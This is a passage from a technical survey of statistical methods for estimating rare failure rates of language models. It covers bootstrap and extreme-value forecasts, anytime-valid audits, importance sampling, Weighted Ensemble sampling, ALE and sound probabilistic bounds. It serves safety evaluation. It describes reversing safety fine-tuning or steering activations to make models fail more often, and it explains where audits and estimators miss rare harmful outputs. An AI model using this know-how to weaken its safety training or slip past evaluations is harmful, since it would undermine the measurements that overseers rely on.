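The bootstrap fails when the variance is infinite, so it does not avoid this assumption, even though it uses only the observed losses. Suppose that 999 outputs cause losses of $1 each and one causes a loss of $10,000, so the mean is about $11. About 37% of resamples leave out the large loss, and the rest include it one or more times. The resampled mean is roughly $1 plus $10 for each copy of the large loss, and the 95% interval runs from about $1 to $31. The interval's width depends almost entirely on one observation, and no resample can contain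 a larger loss than that one.

If the variance is finite, this problem fades as the sample grows, because the largest loss accounts for a shrinking part of the total variation. If the variance is infinite, the largest few losses continue to dominate, so the bootstrap distribution keeps depending on which ones happened to occur. Drawing much smaller resamples can correct this in theory, but the evaluator has to choose their size and rescale the results using the tail index, which is uncertain.

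### Extreme value models

Extreme value theory is used to extrapolate beyond the largest observation. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three patterns. The first applies to heavy tails, the second (the Gumbel) to tails that fall off faster than any power, and the third to some distributions with a fixed upper limit. The evaluator fits one of these patterns to the largest observations and extends it to rarer events.

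When tails are heavy, the evaluator has to estimate the tail index, α, and only the largest losses are informative about it. The usual estimate from the k largest losses has a standard error of about α/√k. With 25 large losses and an estimate of 2, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.8. The variance is finite only if α is above 2, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether it is. Extrapolating to larger losses is similarly uncertain. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that figure across resampled data was 621 years.

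Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the Gumbel pattern to failure rates on individual prompts. They first convert each prompt's failure probability p to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which can take any value, unlike p. For the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts with a higher score should then be a straight line in ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

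In practice, −ln p for the riskiest prompts, where p is the failure probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its value. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 6.1 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, a failure probability of about 0.2%, and 4.1 for the riskiest in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%.

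Jones and colleagues tested this on generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their Gumbel forecasts, fitted only to the highest scores, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A lognormal model fitted to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. This is a strong argument against predicting extremes from the bulk of the data, although the Gumbel forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average (on a logarithmic scale).

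Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful answers. The forecasts also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a related calculation. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The researchers estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and the forecasts were accurate on the rest. But the data contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and was split at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both parts. The test is therefore better evidence about new wordings than about new kinds of request.

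Wang found that a severity curve fitted to errors on easy questions predicted the number of severe errors on hard ones to within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of 21 models. For the other 17, the prediction was too low. The curves had about the same slope on easy and hard questions, but errors at every level of severity were more common on hard questions. A good fit to the easy questions could not have revealed this increase.

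*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends using statistical tail measures only where there is a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise, it recommends reporting stress scenarios, which estimate the loss from a severe but plausible event without giving it a probability. This is sound advice for losses from AI agents, because nobody has yet published a defensible distribution for them.

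### Audits that can stop at any time

Evaluators often choose their next test case after seeing earlier results and stop when they think they have seen enough, which makes ordinary p-values invalid. An evaluator who checks the p-value after every output and keeps going will eventually get a significant result even if there is no real effect.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses the betting approach to allow this flexibility. It tests whether a system's accuracy falls below a required level q on any group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1, then repeatedly picks a group, draws a case from it and updates the wealth. In the simplest version, the auditor bets that the accuracy is only q − δ. A wrong answer multiplies the wealth by (1 − q + δ)/(1 − q), and a right answer multiplies it by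 (q − δ)/q. The auditor declares a failure when the wealth reaches 20. If no group is below q, the chance of ever declaring a failure is at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the cases and whenever the audit stops.

For example, with q = 0.83 and δ = 0.2, each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by about 2.2 and each right answer by about 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row would be enough. If the true accuracy in the chosen group is 60%, the auditor needs about 20 cases on average.

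Zhou and colleagues first audited simulated systems answering science questions. Some of the systems had reduced accuracy in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could establish it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors that had to learn where to look needed more cases but did much better than auditors with a fixed plan.

They then audited a real system that used a language model to extract information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. When the required accuracy was 83%, the best adaptive method detected a failure more often and with fewer cases than every other method except an auditor who knew the weak categories in advance.

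Passing an audit is a weaker result. The auditor sets a budget of m cases for finding a failing group, and starts collecting evidence that the search has failed only after using them. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could do usefully better before the budget runs out, because an adaptive auditor might still find a failure later. A pass means only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failing group. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems with real weaknesses.

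The method also doesn't solve the problem of rare catastrophes. It looks for groups that make up at least 5% of cases and have a low average score, but Model D's $100 million loss occurs once in 10,000 outputs. Betting doesn't reduce the number of clean outputs needed to show that a failure is rare, either. The boldest bet against a failure rate of 0.1% stakes everything on seeing no failures. Each clean output then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.999, so it takes 2,995 of them to reach 20 and rule out that rate, the same number as the rule of three requires.

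## Experiments on failures too rare to sample directly

If two models each pass all 500 prompts, their failure scores are all zero. The t statistic is then zero divided by zero, every value in a rank test is tied, and an exact test gives p = 1. By the rule of three, the upper limit on both failure rates is 0.6%, but one rate could still be many times the other. An evaluator would need about 470,000 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000.

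In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 outputs from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contained no failures. It took roughly 350,000 outputs in total to confirm that fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

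Several research groups published methods in 2026 that aim to estimate such rates from far fewer outputs. Most of these methods estimate how often a model fails when it answers one fixed prompt repeatedly. This rate differs from the failure rate over many prompts and can rank models differently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they gave one answer, choosing the most likely token at each step. Llama looked safer with fewer than about 1,000 random answers per request, but after 10,000 it had failed at least once on 74.0% of the requests, compared with 63.9% for Qwen.

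### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling takes its answers from a less safe model, where failures are common, and then corrects for the switch. If p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the less safe model does, the estimated failure rate from k answers is

estimate = (1/k) Σ hᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where hᵢ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight. An answer that the less safe model writes 1,000 times as often counts for a thousandth as much, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the true rate on average over many repetitions. This requires that the less safe model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

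Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, and a less safe version of it does so half the time. Suppose also that every harmful answer has the same weight, which is then 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 247 of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 247 × 0.0002/500, or 0.99 in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of the true rate. Sampling the original model directly would take 5 million answers to reach the same precision.

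*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* made its less safe versions by altering models' internal activations. It tested five models, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters and four others with up to 8 billion, and compared its estimates with reference rates from 10,000 directly sampled answers per request. Most estimates from 1,000 answers were close to the reference rates, and the paper reports that 500 answers are enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method also needed fewer answers than direct sampling to estimate how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts.

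The references are weak at those low rates. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains no failures about 37% of the time, and the comparison left out requests with a reference of zero. A single failure in 10,000 gives a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of five and still agree with the reference. The paper also gives an estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, a rate too low for any feasible direct sample to check.

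### When a few weights dominate

In practice, harmful answers have very different weights. Suppose the same model, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has two kinds of harmful answer:

| Kind of answer | Probability in the original model | Probability in the less safe model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.00005 |
| Second | 8 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 |

A sample of 500 answers from the less safe model will contain about 200 of the first kind, and about 95% of such samples will contain none of the second. In those samples, the estimate is 200 × 0.00005/500, or 2 in 100,000, five times too low. If the second kind appears once, the estimate is about 162 in 100,000, 16 times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates on average.

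As with rare, very large losses, the sample usually contains no sign of what it has missed. A bootstrap interval would run from about 1.8 to 2.2 in 100,000 and exclude the true rate. A normality check would reject these weighted values just as firmly if the sample had missed nothing, and a rank test would discard the weights that make the estimate valid.

Long answers make uneven weights more likely because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that small discrepancies at each token can build up into highly variable or heavy-tailed weights. If one model gives each token a 10% higher probability than the other does, their probabilities for a 100-token answer differ by a factor of nearly 14,000.

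The weights have finite variance if answers have a maximum length and the less safe model can write everything the original can, because there are only finitely many possible answers. The variance can still be very large if the largest possible weight is enormous. The tail-risk researchers limit that weight by blending the two models at each token and by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. An even blend caps the ratio at 2 per token, which still allows a weight of about 10³⁰ after 100 tokens. Switching back after 10 tokens reduces the cap on the weight to 1,024.

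In one test, Reichherzer and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate 35 failure rates. A single output supplied 99.1% of one estimate. When they drew a new batch from a slightly less safe model, that output did not appear, and the new estimate was 283 times too low. The median error across all 35 rates was only a factor of 1.33, so it did not reveal this failure.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

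In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel from the original model, without using a second one. They pause generation at intervals and give more of the remaining computation to the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful.

For example, an evaluator might start 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and find at the first pause that five look risky. The method then resamples the risky and ordinary partial answers separately so that there are 50 of each. Each group keeps its total weight, so a risky answer now has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001 and an ordinary one has 0.95/50 = 0.019. If three of the risky answers turn out harmful and none of the others do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 3 × 0.001 = 0.003.

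The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the answers, but good grouping reduces its variance. Liu and colleagues group answers first by the model's internal representations and later by a harm score. Uneven weights can still cause problems, since in the example a harmful answer from the ordinary group would count 19 times as much as one from the risky group.

For the rarest failure in their published comparisons, they estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, continued one opening with toxic text. The reference rate was 1.24 in 100,000. The most accurate version of the method used 14,336 outputs per run, and its estimates averaged 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, an error of 1%.

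That figure makes the method look much more precise than it is. The standard deviation between runs was 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the rate being estimated, so even the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 26%. The reference rate comes from only 13 failures in about a million outputs, which gives an interval from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. By the paper's calculation, this version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The same calculation suggests that importance sampling, with a standard deviation of 3.72, was less efficient than direct sampling on this task, although 40 runs are too few to measure such erratic estimates well.

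Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B in five runs of 1,024 outputs each. On three prompts with reference rates of 2.59%, 3.79% and 0.25%, their average Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, while importance sampling was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. The first two rates are high enough to measure directly, so only the third prompt showed a clear gain over direct sampling. For the 2.59% rate, 1,024 direct outputs would give a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, while the Weighted Ensemble estimates varied by 0.52 points between runs.

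Weighted Ensemble has a more convincing advantage when an evaluator changes the definition of harm after sampling. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from 4.39 to 28.9 per 100,000, and reused the old outputs to estimate the new rate. One version of Weighted Ensemble estimated 28.5, while importance sampling estimated 12.1 because the outputs of its less safe model were concentrated on the original kind of failure.

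*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related idea for models whose internals are hidden from the evaluator. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, each the probability of reaching a more severe level from the one before. For example, a rate of 1 in 100,000 could be the product of five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The errors compound, so if each step has an independent relative error of 10%, the product has a relative error of about 22%.

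### Raising the failure rate and extrapolating back

ALE, the method that Reichherzer and colleagues propose, uses two versions of a model, one from before safety fine-tuning and one from after. For every possible next token, it calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability, then reverses that change to a degree set by a parameter α. Setting α = −1 reverses none of the change and gives the fine-tuned model, while α = 0 reverses all of it and gives the earlier model. Larger values push the log-probabilities further in the same direction, past the earlier model, and failures become common.

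The evaluator first scans several values of α without grading any outputs, using token probabilities to find a point, α*, just before the failure rate should level off. Grading one batch there gives a failure rate, P(α*). The same batch also gives the slope s of the log failure rate, which equals the average rate at which the failing outputs' log-probabilities change with α. The evaluator then follows a straight line back to the model of interest, at α = β:

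ln P(β) ≈ ln P(α*) + (β − α*)s

In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12.1%) failed at α* = 4.5. If the slope were 1.7, the line would give a failure rate of about 5.8 in 100,000 for the earlier model and 1.1 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned one. A slope 10% steeper would divide the fine-tuned model's rate by about 2.5. Over a distance of 5.5, a constant curvature of only 0.1 would change the result by a factor of 4.5. The batch at α* can't show how the curve behaves along the rest of the path.

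Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates from Qwen3-8B fine-tunes, 29 on short code expressions and 12 on complete functions. Each direct count contained at least five failures. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates in 37 of the 41 cases, and its median error was a factor of about 1.4 in both groups. Its two worst estimates on complete functions were eight times too low and five times too high.

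The result is good, but the 41 rates exclude a task because ALE gives no estimate when more than half the batch fails. Without that rule, ALE would have overestimated the task's two rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. The researchers added the rule after they had the direct counts for the task, so they still need to test it on new tasks.

Importance sampling did better on short expressions, with a median error of 1.19, but it needed about four times as many graded outputs. On complete functions, where failures take several forms, its worst estimate was 77 times too low (bootstrap interval 50 to about 120) when it used the same batch as ALE. The batch didn't contain the failures that mattered, as in the example with two kinds of harmful answer.

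Grading errors limit all these methods. If a judge wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will appear to fail about 11 times in 10,000, however efficient the sampling is. Even an automatic test can count the wrong thing. For two of the rates on complete functions, all 13 failures in the direct counts came from code that used the safe method of loading a file but didn't handle one type of error. The code failed the security test without showing the weakness the test was meant to detect.

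### A lower limit without sampling error

When a sample contains no harmful answers, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the failure rate is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* improves on this limit by searching for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to occur. A language model assigns an exact probability to every answer, so the method can add up the probabilities of the different harmful answers it finds. If it finds two, with probabilities of 3 in 10 million and 1 in 10 million, the failure rate must be at least 4 in 10 million. The search can use any rule of thumb to decide where to look, because a poor rule makes the limit lower but never invalid.

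The lower limit from a search is certain, unlike a 95% limit, but it is usually very low. On one prompt, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens showed that Llama 3.2 3B fails at least 4.1 times in 10 million at the standard temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Direct sampling with the same budget gave an upper limit of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times as high. For Phi-4 on another prompt, the lower limit was about 3 in 100 trillion and the upper limit was 28%.

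The limits apply only to the chosen sampling settings. The model sampled only from the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step, and lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the Llama limit by a factor of about a trillion. Several experiments also defined harm by a short list of forbidden terms, so the certainty applies only to whether those terms appear.

### Which methods guarantee coverage

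| Method | Main result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling with Clopper-Pearson | Interval | At least 95% coverage for independent outputs |
| Importance sampling | Point estimate | Unbiased, but no interval with guaranteed coverage |
| Weighted Ensemble | Point estimate | Unbiased, and nearly normal if the ensemble is large enough |
| ALE | Point estimate | None unless the curvature has a known limit |
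| Sound probabilistic bounds | Lower limit | Always valid, but no upper limit |

Bootstrap intervals can miss the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues give 95% intervals for the ratio of each estimate to the direct count. For ALE on complete functions, only 7 of the 12 intervals include 1, the ratio at which the two agree.

Unbiased estimates give a crude lower limit on the true failure rate. Since neither importance sampling nor Weighted Ensemble can give a negative estimate, Markov's inequality implies that the estimate exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95% lower limit. To show that a model is safe, an evaluator needs an upper limit, and no such rule gives one. The evaluator would have to know the largest possible weight of any harmful answer, including those that never appeared.

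### Ranking models with a factor-of-three error

If two estimates are each within a factor of three of the truth, they must differ by more than a factor of nine before the order of the models is certain. The sevenfold gap between models A and B in the running example would be too small to establish their order.

Typical errors are smaller, so a less strict standard is reasonable. On short expressions, the ratios of ALE's estimates to the direct counts had a geometric standard deviation of 1.78. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, two estimates must differ by a factor of about 4.9 to be significantly different at the 5% level. On complete functions, the geometric standard deviation was 2.36, which raises the required factor to about 11. Noise in the direct counts adds to this variation, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower. ALE can therefore distinguish a rate of 1 in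 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, but it can't reliably detect a halving of the rate.

When ALE compares a model before and after fine-tuning, both estimates come from one batch, and their ratio depends only on the slope. This removes some of the error, but ALE gives estimates only when the slope is positive, and a positive slope always makes the fine-tuned model look safer. An evaluator who wants to know whether fine-tuning helped therefore also needs some direct evidence.

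Errors in estimating rare failures matter less when the goal is to estimate an average failure rate over many prompts, because a few prompts with high failure rates can account for most of that average, and those rates are easy to measure by direct sampling.

### Scoring rare-event estimates

Researchers who compare these methods must choose an error measure, a problem similar to choosing a statistical test. Mistaking a probability of 1 in a million for 1 in a billion adds very little to the squared error on the ordinary scale. It adds much more on the logarithmic scale, but there the error is infinite if the estimate is zero.

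Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the penalty is

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, from t = q to t = p

They then multiply it by q^(a−2), so that being wrong by a given factor brings about the same penalty whatever the rate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent a controls how heavily the score penalizes errors in each direction. At a = 1.5, the penalty is about 3.0 for both an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low, if ε is negligible. At a = 2, the penalty is 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate. The score is *proper*, meaning that a researcher who is unsure of the true rate can't improve the expected score by reporting an estimate above or below their honest average.

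Parulekar and Liu applied the score to transformers with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. The reference rates, calculated from about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. With a = 1.5, their own method, which divides the problem into successive steps, beat an older method called QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With a = 2, QLD scored better because it tended to overestimate, which that score penalises only lightly.

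Evaluators therefore have to choose a score based on the consequences of each kind of error before they compare results. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model might accept false alarms to avoid missing a danger, while one allocating a limited auditing budget might not. Calculating the score also requires a known true rate, so evaluators can use it to compare methods on a benchmark but not to measure the error of a new estimate. The benchmark's reference rates are themselves noisy. At 1 in a billion, each is based on about four expected events and has a standard error of about 48%.

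The same score reverses the ranking of the two methods in Reichherzer and colleagues' results on complete functions. By median error, importance sampling on ALE's own batch was slightly better than ALE, with a factor of 1.30 against 1.39. With a = 2 and ε = 0, the average penalty is about 7.8 for importance sampling and 0.5 for ALE. Nearly all of the 7.8 comes from two severe underestimates, which have little effect on the median.
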